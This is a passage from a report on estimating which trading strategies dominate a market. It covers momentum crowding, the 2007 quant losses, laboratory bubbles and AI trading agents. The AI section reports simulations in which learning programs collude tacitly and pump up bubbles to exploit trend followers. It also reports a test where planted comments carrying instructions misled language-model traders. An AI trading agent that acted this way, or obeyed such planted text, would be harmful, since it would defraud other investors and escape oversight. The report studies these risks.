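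The measure relies on momentum traders buying or selling whole baskets of shares at once, which makes the prices of the shares in a basket move together. The calculation has four steps.

1. At the end of each month, rank shares by their return over the past year, leaving out the latest month. Take the top tenth (winners) and the bottom tenth (losers).
2. For each of these shares, take the past 52 weekly returns and remove the part explained by its industry, the market, company size and value.
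3. Calculate the correlation between what remains of each share's return and that of the rest of its group.
4. Average these correlations within each group, then average the two groups:

$$\text{comomentum}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar\rho_{\text{winners}}+\bar\rho_{\text{losers}}\right)$$

Suppose each group contains 100 stocks, and news about individual companies moves each stock by about 4% a week. If momentum trading also pushes all the stocks in a group in the same direction, typically by 0.5% a week, the correlation is about 0.10. Doubling that push raises the correlation to about 0.23. From 1965 to 2011, the measured correlation averaged 0.092 and ranged from 0.037 to 0.241.

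Lou and Polk sorted the months into five equal groups by comomentum, after removing the part that past market returns and volatility could explain. They then tracked a momentum portfolio formed in each month.

| Comomentum when the portfolio was formed | Average monthly return, year 1 | Average monthly return, year 2 | Days in first 3 months with a loss above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of months | 0.88% | 0.24% | 8.4% |
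| Second | 0.68% | −0.22% | 7.9% |
| Middle | 0.71% | −0.43% | 10.1% |
| Fourth | 0.67% | −0.90% | 14.1% |
| Highest fifth | −0.18% | −0.84% | 22.5% |

Momentum trading made lasting gains when few traders did it, but lost money for two years when many did. Lou and Polk conclude that a few momentum traders help prices catch up with news, while many push prices too far. This agrees with the simulated markets in which trend followers earn less as their share of wealth grows.

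The same measure gives the opposite result for value investing. When cheap shares moved together unusually strongly, a value strategy earned about 1.2% a month more over the next two years than when they did not. Value investors stop buying once a share no longer looks cheap, but momentum traders have no similar signal to stop.

The main doubt is whether comomentum measures a crowd, since shares may also move together because the same news affects them. Lou and Polk tested this and found that comomentum did not forecast returns from 1927 to 1964, when institutions owned little of the market and few professionals traded baskets of shares. Since 1980 it has forecast reversals much better among shares that institutions own heavily than among others. The correlation of the same shares a year earlier, before they became winners or losers, forecast nothing.

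These checks make crowding the most likely explanation, though some of the effect overlaps with volatility. Across all months, momentum returned 1.07 percentage points a month less over the first two years after high readings than after low ones. Controlling for market volatility in the year when the shares became winners or losers cuts this gap to 0.61 points. The measure also doesn't reveal investors' motives. It rose in 2008, when investors sold financial shares that had already fallen, and some of them were probably cutting risk rather than following a momentum rule. The motive may not matter for forecasting the next order, but it does matter for guessing when the selling will stop.

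Using the estimate would have improved returns less than the table suggests. A trader who followed momentum every month would have earned about 0.55% a month in the first year after choosing the shares. Sitting out the most crowded fifth of months would have raised the average only to 0.59%, counting the idle months as zero. Avoiding sudden losses is a bigger benefit. Betting against the crowd's shares in the second year after a high reading would have earned 0.84% a month, before the costs of trading and borrowing shares. Sorting the months into fifths uses the whole sample, which nobody had at the time, but the gap in returns was slightly larger when Lou and Polk ranked each month using only a rolling window of 10 or 20 years.

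They also tested a faster rule for trading with the crowd, which ranks shares on six months of returns instead of a year. It earned 2.21% in the month after the most crowded fifth of months, while the slower rule earned no more than usual in the month after a crowded reading. The profit therefore depended on reacting sooner than most of the crowd, as in the earlier models of buying ahead of trend followers. This was a single extra test, though, and other look-back periods might have given different results.

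These profits are all simulated, and Lou and Polk have some evidence that real traders did not earn them. Comomentum tends to be high after a good year for momentum, so money seems to flow into the strategy because of its past returns. If most momentum traders had estimated how crowded the strategy was and acted on the estimate, they would have pulled money out as crowding increased.

### The quant losses of August 2007

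In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful "quant" funds, which choose shares by computer model, lost more in three days than was possible according to their models. Most of them held equal amounts of shares long and short so that market moves would cancel out. The S&P 500 index rose on both 7 and 8 August, when the heavy losses began. By the end of that week or shortly afterwards, the financial press had reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30%.

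The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better. With $N$ shares, the amount it holds of share $i$ is

$$\omega_i=-\frac{1}{N}\left(R_i-R_m\right)$$

where $R_i$ is yesterday's return on the share and $R_m$ is the average. The strategy profits when price moves reverse and loses when they continue. They assumed total positions of eight times the investors' own money, which they calculated a fund would have needed in 2006 to earn what the strategy had earned with less borrowing in 1998.

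The simulated fund gained 2.0% on Monday, then lost 4.6% on Tuesday, 11.3% on Wednesday and 11.4% on Thursday. On Friday it gained 23.7%. Adding up these daily returns shows how much the week's result depended on when a manager cut positions:

| What the manager did | Return for the week |
|---|---|
| Held everything | −1.7% |
| Cut positions by half before Thursday's opening | −7.8% |
| Closed everything before Thursday's opening | −14.0% |
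| Closed everything at Thursday's close | −25.4% |

These figures leave out trading costs, and a manager can only hold on if lenders allow it.

Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Their selling lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and their buying back of borrowed shares raised the prices of shares that similar funds had sold short. Those funds then hit their own loss limits and sold too. The recovery on Friday fits this explanation, because a price change caused by new information about companies would probably have lasted.

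The same simulated strategy had no comparable losses in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was failing. By 2007, some signs of crowding were visible. The strategy's average daily return, before costs and without heavy borrowing, had dropped from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, while assets in the relevant kinds of hedge fund had grown to more than \$160 billion. Despite these signs, Khandani and Lo think the losses were probably so large partly because traders generally didn't realize how crowded these strategies had become.

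In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) looked for earlier signs of funds closing positions. They ranked the shares in a broad US index by five common signals, three based on value and two on momentum. If funds are closing positions based on such rankings, shares at the top and bottom should trade more than those in the middle. Before July 2007, the rankings never explained more than 5% of the differences in trading volume between companies. The figure rose from late July and passed 10% in early August.

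A fund running this calculation every day might have noticed the selling a week or so before the worst losses. It would not have known how much the sellers had left to sell, or how large a loss would force other funds to sell too. Goldman Sachs's asset management arm, which ran one of the funds that lost money, concluded afterwards that there had been no clear early warning. Khandani and Lo chose their five signals after the event, which makes the warning look clearer than it would have at the time.

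In the 2007 paper they wrote that some professionals already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even people directly involved may not have been aware of the wider situation. They stress that all their evidence is indirect, since they had no access to any fund's trades.

If their explanation is right, the managers lost money because they had no estimate of how many rivals held the same positions. They knew their own models well, but not how many others were using similar ones or when lenders would force those others to sell. Peffer and Llacay's simulated trader had a similar problem when it had an accurate model of how its rivals valued assets but not of their risk limits. Khandani and Lo think that some investors may have spotted the distorted prices on Thursday night and bought on Friday. Those investors would have profited by correctly inferring why others were selling,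 but nobody has identified them.

### Confusion or expectations about others

Experimenters can control what each participant in a laboratory market knows. A common design, which Smith, Suchanek and Williams introduced in 1988, uses a share that pays a random dividend in each of 15 periods and is worthless afterwards. If the dividend averages 24 cents, the share is worth \$3.60 at the start and 24 cents less after each period. Participants can work this out, yet prices often climb far above this value and then crash.

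A participant who pays too much may not understand that the share loses value, or may understand this and expect to sell to someone else at a higher price. Only the second participant is predicting what other traders will do.

In *To See Is to Believe*, Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan (2014) separated traders' own understanding of a share from their beliefs about whether others understood it. They trained participants to understand how the share's value declines, but publicly announced in only some markets that everyone had been trained. Since the training gave people the same understanding in both cases, any difference between the markets must come from what participants believed about one another. The announcement substantially reduced mispricing, so without it some participants who understood the share had been trading at the wrong price because they doubted that others understood it.

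Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa (2017), in *It Is Not Just Confusion!*, asked participants to forecast prices before trading began. Some faced five other people, while others faced five computer traders that always traded on the share's true value. With the computers, a forecast far from that value can only reflect the participant's own confusion, so any extra error in the all-human markets comes from uncertainty about the other people. Each accounted for about half of the median participant's error in the all-human markets.

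Uncertainty about others had a larger effect on the forecasts of participants with a perfect score on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. Among low scorers, the effect was not statistically significant. Since the most careful reasoners adjusted their forecasts most to the presence of other people, someone who sees an overpriced share rising, as Hoare's Bank did, may have good reason not to expect the price to return to value soon.

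These experiments are the clearest evidence that people form expectations about other traders, because they changed those expectations while holding the share's value fixed. But their main results concern prices and forecasts, not whether participants with more accurate expectations about others earned more. A trader can know that other people may overpay without knowing when they will stop, and Tiger and Soros both lost money in 1999 because they misjudged the timing.

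## Do AI trading agents model and exploit other traders?

AI traders are easier to study than human ones because researchers can rerun the same market many times, replace one trader, and sometimes read the reasons a trader wrote down before each order. These experiments show that AI traders can profit from other traders' habits without building an explicit model of those traders. The clearest case of an AI trader building such a model and earning more with it comes from a single experiment with language models.

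### Learning to hold back

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, observe the payoff and repeat what paid well. Q-learning, a common version, keeps a table with an estimated long-run payoff for every pair of a state $s$ (such as the last price and the latest news) and an action $a$ (how much to buy or sell). After each trade it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\text{profit}+\rho\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

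Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the latest experience, $\rho$ is the weight on future profits, and $s'$ is the state that follows the trade. The program usually picks the action with the highest entry but sometimes picks a random one, less often as training goes on. The table doesn't refer to other traders, whose behaviour affects the entries only through the profits and states that follow each trade.

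*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several such programs trade as speculators with private information about an asset's value. The other participants are naive traders, a market maker, and long-term investors who ignore the information.

Speculators with the same information reduce one another's profits by trading on it. Suppose two of them know that a share priced at \$100 is worth \$110, and each share they buy raises the price by 10 cents. If each buys the amount that maximizes its own profit given what the other buys, they buy about 33 shares each, the price rises to about \$106.67, and each makes about \$111. If both held back to 25 shares, the price would rise only to \$105 and each would make \$125. But either could then make about \$141 by buying 37 shares while the other still bought 25, so holding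 back is hard to sustain without an agreement.

The programs often learned to avoid aggressive trading, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that in quiet markets, the programs learned that aggressive trading pushes the price past a threshold, after which the others also trade aggressively and everyone earns less. In very noisy markets, a program that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck rated that trade lower and rarely tried it again. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of noise, the programs competed.

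### Learning to pump up a price

A basic Q-learner only reacts to past outcomes. Dou, Goldstein and Ji next studied programs that plan by predicting how a trade today will change tomorrow's market. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with a few informed speculators, positive-feedback investors (trend followers), and arbitrageurs with limited capacity to trade against mispricing.

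When the asset's value rises, the planning speculators buy together and push the price above the new value. The trend followers buy because the price has risen, and the speculators sell while the price falls back to the new value. The same strategy works in reverse after bad news. The basic Q-learners did not find this strategy.

Extending the earlier example of buying ahead of trend followers shows why speculators would need to act together, and why it matters how much the trend followers buy. A share's value again rises from \$100 to \$110, and the speculators know a day before everyone else. Each share they buy on the first day raises the price by 10 cents. On the second day they sell everything, and arbitrageurs short 10 shares for every dollar the price is above \$110. Trend followers buy either 5 shares for every dollar the price rose on the first day, as in the earlier example, or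 12.

| Shares the speculators buy | Price on day 1 | Price on day 2 if followers buy 5 per dollar | Profit per share | Price on day 2 if followers buy 12 per dollar | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | \$105 | \$112.50 | \$7.50 | \$116 | \$11 |
| 100 | \$110 | \$115 | \$5 | \$122 | \$12 |
| 200 | \$120 | \$120 | \$0 | \$134 | \$14 |

With weak followers, competition among speculators removes the profit, as before. With strong followers, each speculator's buying raises the profit per share for the rest, so they gain by buying together. This fits Dou's finding that the programs settled on creating bubbles when feedback trading was strong. In the bottom row with strong followers, the followers lose \$5,760, of which the speculators collect \$2,800. If arbitrageurs could sell twice as many shares on the second day, the price would reach only \$122 and the profit would shrink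 to \$2 a share, so the scheme depends on the limits arbitrageurs face.

Dou describes two obstacles to coordinating on such a path. Once the price is far above value, each speculator profits more by selling before the others than by keeping to the original plan. And if one cheats early, no large bubble forms, so the others have little means of punishing the cheater. The programs overcame both obstacles with a more elaborate version of the price-threshold retaliation that the basic Q-learners had learned.

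The planning programs exploit trend followers, but they don't need an explicit model of them to do so. A planner needs to predict how the price will respond to its trades, and that response includes the followers' reactions. Profit at the followers' expense is therefore poor evidence that an AI trader has a model of them. If the followers left, a trader with an explicit model of who is in the market could look for evidence of their departure, while the planner would have to lose some money before its predictions adjusted.

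### Do the simulations carry over to real markets?

People may behave differently in a laboratory experiment than in ordinary life. Goldstein argues this is unlikely with AI agents, because "they do not know the difference between the two", and so considers the results quite credible for real markets.

That argument covers only the program, but a program's behaviour also depends on the market around it. In Goldstein's results, the speculators colluded at low and high levels of noise but not in between, and they created bubbles when feedback trading was strong. To predict what such programs would do on a real exchange, a researcher would have to know how noisy the market is, how strongly its trend followers react, and how many rivals run similar programs.

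Goldstein also writes that researchers run simulations partly because they have no data on which market players use which algorithms. So nobody can yet check the simulations against trading records. His evidence supports the claim that similar programs would probably behave in similar ways under similar conditions, but it doesn't show that those conditions exist.

Training is also cheaper in a simulation, where a program can make thousands of losing trades while it explores, and the market stays the same while it learns. A firm training a program with its own money would allow far fewer losing trades, and its rivals would respond. Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) begin to study rivals' responses in *The Limits of AI Trading* by asking when AI traders outperform humans who anticipate their behaviour.

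### A learner that others can predict

Banerjee and Szydlowski take the other side of the problem and ask how well-informed investors would trade against a Q-learner. In Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025), *Trading against Algorithms*, the learner's state boils down to one number, $Q$, its current estimate of how much better it is to buy than to sell. The estimate and the learner's holding $N$ follow

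$$dQ=-\alpha Q\,dt+2\alpha\,dR,\qquad N=\frac{1-e^{-Q/\beta}}{1+e^{-Q/\beta}}$$

where $dR$ is the latest return on the share, including dividends and after interest. A good return raises $Q$, and the learner buys. Without further good returns, $Q$ fades and the learner sells. It is a trader that chases realised returns, and its holding always lies between −1 and 1 share.

Anyone who can see prices and dividends can calculate $Q$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05 a day, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $Q$ is zero. A return of \$1 raises $Q$ to 0.10 and the learner's holding to 0.46 shares. If nothing else happens, $Q$ halves in two weeks and the holding falls to 0.24, so the other investors know roughly how much the learner is about to sell. They don't need to identify anybody's orders, which was the main obstacle for the order classifiers described earlier. Banerjee and Szydlowski first assume that investors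 know $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and say that their analysis still holds when they relax this assumption.

Although the learner chases returns, returns tend to reverse over every horizon because the other investors anticipate its trades. Good news raises the learner's demand and pushes the price up, which lowers the return that buyers can expect afterwards. Someone who ran a variance-ratio test on this market would conclude that contrarians dominate it. The learner also makes prices more volatile, most of all when $Q$ is near zero, because a small change in its estimate then changes its holding most.

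The rational investors earn trading gains from the learner because they can foresee its orders and it ignores theirs. The learner can still make money if most other investors want to bet against the share to offset risks elsewhere in their finances. Their selling lowers the price, and the learner discovers that buying is profitable. It earns this profit by taking on a risk that others want to shed, and investors' average welfare can rise too. The learner's profit therefore isn't evidence that it predicted other traders.

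This theoretical model treats all algorithmic traders as a single large learner, which assumes they act alike. If real learners differ, their combined holding would be harder to calculate.

### Do language models trade on value or on trends?

A language model needs no training in the market before it trades. It reads a description of the market and recent prices, then writes an answer. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 such models by repeating an earlier laboratory experiment with people. Six agents forecast the price of a share for 50 periods, and the price depends on their average forecast $\bar p^{\,e}$ for the next period:

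$$p_t=\frac{\bar p^{\,e}_{t+1}+3}{1.05}$$

The share pays an average dividend of 3 and the interest rate is 5%, so its value is 60. An agent earns up to 1,300 points a period for an accurate forecast, and nothing if the forecast is off by more than 7. Agents don't know the formula or one another's forecasts.

When all six agents ran on the same model, the models fell into three groups. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

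| Behaviour | Models |
|---|---|
| Bubbles | o3-mini, o3, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B in every run, Qwen3-32B in 40% of runs |
| Forecasts at or very near value | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash |
| No bubbles, but biased forecasts | Seven others, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o Mini |

People formed bubbles in five of six markets. Saxena and colleagues think bubbles come from models of moderate ability, which can extrapolate a trend aggressively but don't settle on the value. Consistent with this, Qwen3-14B stopped forming bubbles when they switched off its reasoning mode.

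In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had 14 language models place buy and sell orders with simulated money. In some markets, 20 agents running on the same model traded a share worth 14 over 20 rounds, and in others, 24 agents were split between two models. The agents also forecast prices, and after a rise they expected further rises. A 10% rise in the latest period raised their forecast return over the next ten periods by about 6 percentage points, even though the share's value never changed.

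The size of the mispricing varied widely between models. The mean squared gap between price and value was 0.001 with DeepSeek V3 and 113.8 with Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama figure corresponds to a typical error of nearly 11 on a share worth 14. Newer versions of the same model could behave very differently. The mean squared gap was only 0.05 with Llama 3.3, and it fell from 49.7 with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.25 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. An outsider who learned how one version trades would have to start again after an update.

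Agents trade on value most reliably when they are given an estimate of it. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a noisy estimate of a share's value each round and mixed them with naive traders who bought and sold at random. The value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Prices tracked value more closely as agents replaced more of the naive traders, and this held for all three models they tested.

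With no naive traders left, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The less a model traded in response to a given mispricing, the larger the gap it left. Random traders are easy to improve on, though, because their orders don't pull the price towards value, and any trader who bought when the price was below the estimate would have helped move it there.

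### Do they reason about when others will sell?

Ouyang and Sui's agents kept notes on their plans and what they had learned, and another language model scored each note from 0 to 1 on 20 types of reasoning. When the price was above value, notes scored 0.21 higher for knowingly buying an overpriced share to sell to a later buyer, 0.18 higher for chasing momentum, and 0.05 higher for worrying about when the other agents would sell. The content of the notes also predicted the agents' orders.

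The 0.21 overstates how much the agents' thinking changed, because an agent can only note that a share is overpriced when it is overpriced. The scores also measure what the agents wrote rather than what they earned, and 20 traders in one market cannot all sell at the top. The same agents tended to sell shares that had gained and keep those that had lost, as human investors often do, and their notes showed more of this during bubbles. This habit would make it harder to carry out a plan to ride a bubble to its peak.

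The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes a game in which each investor in a mutual fund can either withdraw early for a smaller but certain payoff or stay for a larger one that shrinks as others withdraw. Q-learning agents coordinated well but withdrew too often when the fund might default. Language-model agents reasoned about what the other investors should do, but their beliefs about those investors differed, which made the outcome harder to predict.

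The best evidence that AI agents can profit from reasoning about other traders comes from a second experiment by Saxena and colleagues. They put one agent running on a stronger model in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, which chase trends and form bubbles. Forecasting the true value of 60 fails in this market. If the five forecast 400 and the stronger agent forecasts 60, the price is about 330, so the stronger agent has to predict what the trend chasers will forecast next.

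Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini both based their forecasts on value at first, but later stopped. GPT-5 Mini changed gradually, first blending value with the trend and then extrapolating the trend. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to write about how the other participants were forecasting, predicted their next forecasts, and based its own on those predictions.

| The sixth agent | Its average points per period | Average for the five Qwen3-14B agents | Periods for the price to fall by half after the peak |
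|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 8.6 |

Averaged over 15 runs, Gemini-3-Flash earned 38% more than its rivals, while GPT-5 Mini earned less than the agents it was copying. Adding Gemini-3-Flash, the agent that best predicted the other traders, also made bubbles form and burst faster.

The experiment rewards accurate forecasts and involves no trading, so Gemini-3-Flash did not get its higher score by taking profits from its rivals. The Qwen agents scored only 4% less alongside it than alongside GPT-5 Mini. Like Peffer and Llacay's simulated trader, Gemini also started with some knowledge that real traders have to infer. When Saxena and colleagues showed it the instructions, it recognised the original experiment, and its written reasons sometimes mentioned the price formula, which was not in its instructions.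 But it did not know how high the human bubbles had risen, and its forecasts responded to the prices it saw, so memory alone doesn't explain its success.

The recognition weakens Goldstein's argument about realism because, unlike a Q-learner, a language model that has read the original paper can sometimes distinguish a laboratory market from a real exchange.

### Do they switch style as people do?

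The switching models used to estimate the strategy mix assume that traders move towards whichever style has recently earned more. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini did something similar when they switched from value trading to following trends. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested switching more systematically in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, with 32 agents trading five large US shares at their actual prices through 2024. Each agent started as a value trader or a technical trader and could switch every ten trading days. It saw its own results, the results it would have had in the other style, and how many agents used each style.

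The researchers tested four traits, giving each to half of the agents by describing it in their instructions. They then checked whether those agents switched, or refused to switch, as theory predicts for people with that trait. They repeated the test with four models.

| Trait | Predicted behaviour | Models that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Stay in the same style after losses | All four |
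| Herding | Move to the more popular style | Qwen only |
| Sensitivity to relative wealth | Move to the style that has earned more | GPT-4o-mini only |
| Sensitivity to mispricing | Move to value trading when prices stray from value | None |

The loss aversion results are strong, with p-values of 0.004 or less. The other two successes, out of twelve tests on the remaining traits, each had a p-value of 0.04. If the tests were independent and none of these traits had any effect, at least two of the twelve would be significant about 12% of the time. Traders that followed simple coded rules passed all four tests, so the method can detect the behaviour when it is there.

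If these results carry over, a switching model estimated on human traders would poorly describe a market of such agents. Its central assumption, that money follows recent profits, held for one language model in four, and only weakly. But Li and colleagues measured whether agents act out a personality described in a prompt, while Saxena and colleagues' agents had no assigned style and switched on their own when their forecasts stopped earning points. Agents may switch more readily to improve their results than to follow a prompt that describes a trader who switches.

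Instructions do not reliably control how an AI agent trades. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two existing simulators in which language models play value, momentum and noise investors, and made each investor's description more cautious in steps. Orders should have become smaller at each step, but in five of the six combinations of simulator and investor type, at least one step made them larger. One group of value investors went from orders of 0.26% of their wealth to 2.10% between the two most cautious descriptions. Rewording a description without changing its meaning also changed the agents' orders by more than ordinary randomness would in 44% of comparisons. A firm may therefore not know its agent's trading style, even though it wrote the instructions.

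### Similar models as a predictable crowd

Thousands of agents running on a few similar models might be easier to forecast than thousands of people. Ross and colleagues showed seven models the same 64 trading situations, which varied in mispricing, recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's orders that mispricing explained and compared what remained. If two models' remaining orders have an average correlation $\bar\rho$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, then the average order of $n$ models has a remaining variance of

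$$\frac{(1-\bar\rho)\,\sigma^2}{n}+\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

Only the first term disappears as models are added. Ross and colleagues estimated $\sigma^2$ at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

Their concern is that these shared errors do not cancel out, but a trader can use them to forecast the crowd. Under the same formula, the part of one model's orders that mispricing does not explain has a correlation of $\sqrt{\bar\rho}$, or about 0.69, with the average of that part across a large crowd of other models. A trader could show one model today's public information and use its answer to predict nearly half of the variation in that average. Some of this variation is probably a shared response to trends and analysts' opinions, which is what a forecaster of the strategy mix wants to know.

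Correlation was higher between more capable models on both general capability scores the researchers used, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. The 21 pairs are few and all come from the same seven models, so they are not independent, and the relationship is less certain than its p-values suggest.

Real crowds would be less predictable than this, because Ross and colleagues gave every model the same situation, while real agents have different instructions and holdings. Ouyang and Sui could raise or lower the speculation in a market of agents by changing their instructions, which outsiders rarely see. But their agents' trades followed their forecasts much more closely than human investors' trades do, so an outsider who could guess the forecasts could better predict the orders.

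Markets that mix models can still be unstable. Saxena and colleagues ran a market with six different models 50 times. Just two of the six formed bubbles when they traded only with copies of themselves, but bubbles appeared in about half of the mixed runs, sometimes after 25 calm periods. A forecaster who correctly identified all six models would therefore still not know whether to expect a bubble.

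Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents can learn how people respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents because they cannot translate an agent's decision rule into human concepts. But predicting an agent doesn't always require understanding it. Banerjee and Szydlowski's investors need only a formula, and someone with access to the same language model can run it and see what it does. Brunnermeier's worry therefore applies most to private models that nobody else can run.

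A crowd's agreement can help or harm traders, depending on whether its information is right. Ross and colleagues added eight comments a round to their simulated market, all saying that the published estimate of value was 25 to 30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. When the true value rose to 120, agents who believed the comments thought the share was worth about 92 to 96, so they sold at 100 when they should have bought.

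When only language models traded, prices ended up five to seven times as far from value as in a market of only naive traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 54% and Gemini 68%. All three did so 100% of the time when the comments were mixed and harmless. The planted comments included an instruction, so the test measured obedience to them as well as errors of judgement, and each condition had only three runs. Still, a trader who knew what the agents were reading could have predicted their mistake.

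### Why rules about intent miss learned manipulation

Goldstein writes that regulators have traditionally required evidence of communication or intent before they act against collusion, on the view that people can hardly sustain it otherwise. The planning speculators exchanged no messages and their owners asked only for profit, so an investigator would find neither. The scheme exists in the values that each program learned, and no person may have known about it. Goldstein concludes that rules may have to change when the traders are algorithms.

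Dropping the requirement and punishing the trading pattern would instead risk punishing legitimate traders. An informed investor who buys on good news, watches trend followers push the price too high, and then sells to them leaves almost the same record as a manipulator. In the calculation above, a lone speculator with weak followers would buy 100 shares and sell them for \$5 more the next day, which most people would not call manipulation.

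A regulator with access to the programs could get around this by rerunning them. It could remove the trend followers from a simulated market and see whether the speculators still pushed prices above value, or add a rival that refuses to cooperate and see whether the others retaliate. Language models can provide another kind of evidence, since many of them write down their plans. An agent's written plan to sell an overpriced share to a later buyer looks a lot like intent, but the law can punish only the agent's owner, who may not have read the plan.

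## Can an estimate keep up when the mix changes and others adapt?

A trader estimates the strategy mix from past days but trades on it later. If the mix changes faster than the trader can learn it, the estimate is out of date by the time the trader trusts it. Other traders also adapt, and some may try to mislead anyone who learns from the market.

### What moves the mix

Money flows to funds that have recently done well, and traders drop a losing style for a winning one, as the switching models assume. But faster flows don't necessarily settle the mix sooner. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* describes experiments in which the reinvestment rate ranged from 0.1 to 3, and the toy market approached its long-run range of mixes at roughly the same speed whatever the rate. Changing the volatility of naive trading, which determines how noisy every strategy's returns are, affected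 that speed much more. In such a market, the recent returns that attract money are mostly due to luck.

New entrants change the mix directly, and they can also change how existing traders behave. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, models a market in which all investors see the same public record and each has an imperfect private clue about the asset. When some investors adopt a more capable forecasting algorithm, they rely more on the public record and less on their clues, so prices carry less private information. The precision of that information falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when the new algorithm arrives, and to 2.07 after everyone retrains on the new prices. In one example, much of the further loss after retraining came from investors who had kept their old algorithm and only refitted it. An outsider who had measured how those investors react to news would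 have to measure again, even though none of them had changed strategy.

The modeller's own trades can also distort the evidence. One small trader can ignore this, but many traders who study the same prices may reach the same estimate and act together. Aldridge's riders push the price only right after it changes direction, when new riders and earlier ones closing their positions trade the same way. During a run of rises or falls, their orders cancel out.

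In the running example, trend followers push the price by a tenth of the news scale. If riders trade as much as the trend followers, the next return has the same sign as the last with probability 0.54 when the last two returns had the same sign and 0.62 when they had opposite signs, or 0.57 overall. Someone who counts how often signs repeat, without knowing about the riders, would estimate the feedback at 0.18 of the news scale, almost double the trend followers' actual push. If the riders left, this estimate would fall even though no trend follower had left. Comparing the 0.54 with the 0.62 would reveal the riders, but detecting a gap that small at two standard errors takes about 650 days of data.

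Rivals can also model the trader. The estimate in the running example uses only public prices, so a rival can compute it and buy just ahead of the trader, as Banerjee and Szydlowski's investors do with their Q-learner. *The Gift Exchange Game* (Damer, Gini and Rosenschein, 2019) studies a more active form of this in a deliberately simple game, where a player chooses moves to steer a learning opponent toward the actions the player wants.

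### Sixty days of evidence

Suppose trend followers take over the market in the running example today and dominate it for 60 trading days, nearly three months. The trader starts with even odds between trend followers and contrarians, counts repeated signs, and needs a probability of 0.667 to cover trading costs. Over 60 days, repeats outnumber flips by about 4.8 on average, so

$$\text{odds} \approx 1.17^{\,4.8} \approx 2.1, \qquad P_T \approx 0.68$$

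After 60 days of average evidence, the trader is only just ready to trade, but luck can move the result far from that average. By then, the trader has about a 49% chance of being above the threshold, and about a 10% chance of being equally confident that contrarians dominate and so trading the wrong way. Using the size of each move as well as its sign would raise the figure for average evidence to about 0.77, provided news is normally distributed.

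The estimate's delay hurts the trader more at the end of a spell than at the start. Suppose trend followers dominate for 120 days and contrarians then take over. With average evidence, the estimate passes 0.667 on day 55, and the trader then makes 65 one-day trades that earn 0.2% each after costs, or 13% in total. By day 120 the estimate has reached 0.82. It takes another 65 days to fall back to 0.667, and the trader loses 0.4% on each of those days, or 26% in total.

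A longer spell would not have helped. If the trader gives every past day equal weight, the estimate takes as long to fall back to the threshold as it spent rising above it, and each losing day costs twice what a winning day earned. If neither group dominates after day 120, repeats and flips balance out and the estimate does not fall on average. The trader then keeps paying 0.1% a day to trade on a forecast that has stopped working, unless the list of possibilities includes a market with no net feedback.

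### How long an advantage takes to confirm

A trader might hope to notice from falling profits that an estimate has gone stale. A formula that *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* takes from Farmer's earlier work shows how slow that is. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, and a simple holding of the S&P 500 has a yearly ratio of about 0.5. If one strategy's ratio exceeds another's by $\Delta S$, the number of years needed to confirm the difference at $z$ standard deviations is about

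$$\tau = \left(\frac{z}{\Delta S}\right)^2$$

An advantage of 0.1, a 20% improvement on holding the index, takes $(2/0.1)^2 = 400$ years to confirm at two standard deviations. An advantage of 0.5 takes 16 years, and an advantage of 1 takes four. The same calculation per trade gives the 900 one-day trades that the trader in the running example needs.

The formula describes the easy case, because it assumes independent, normally distributed returns in a market whose behaviour never changes. No real market has kept its mix of traders fixed for 400 years, so a trader can confirm only large advantages from profits and has to judge small ones by whether the reasoning behind them still holds.

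### Four ways to forget

Traders who expect the mix to change can give old data less weight. Every method for doing this makes estimates less accurate in a stable market but quicker to adjust in a changing one. The figures below come from applying these methods to the running example, using only sign counts and assuming that dominance switches between trend followers and contrarians.

A rolling window uses only the latest days. Suppose the trader trades every day on whichever group the window favours.

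| Window | Picks the wrong group in a long stable spell | Days on the right side if dominance switches every 250 days | Days on the right side if it switches every 1,000 days |
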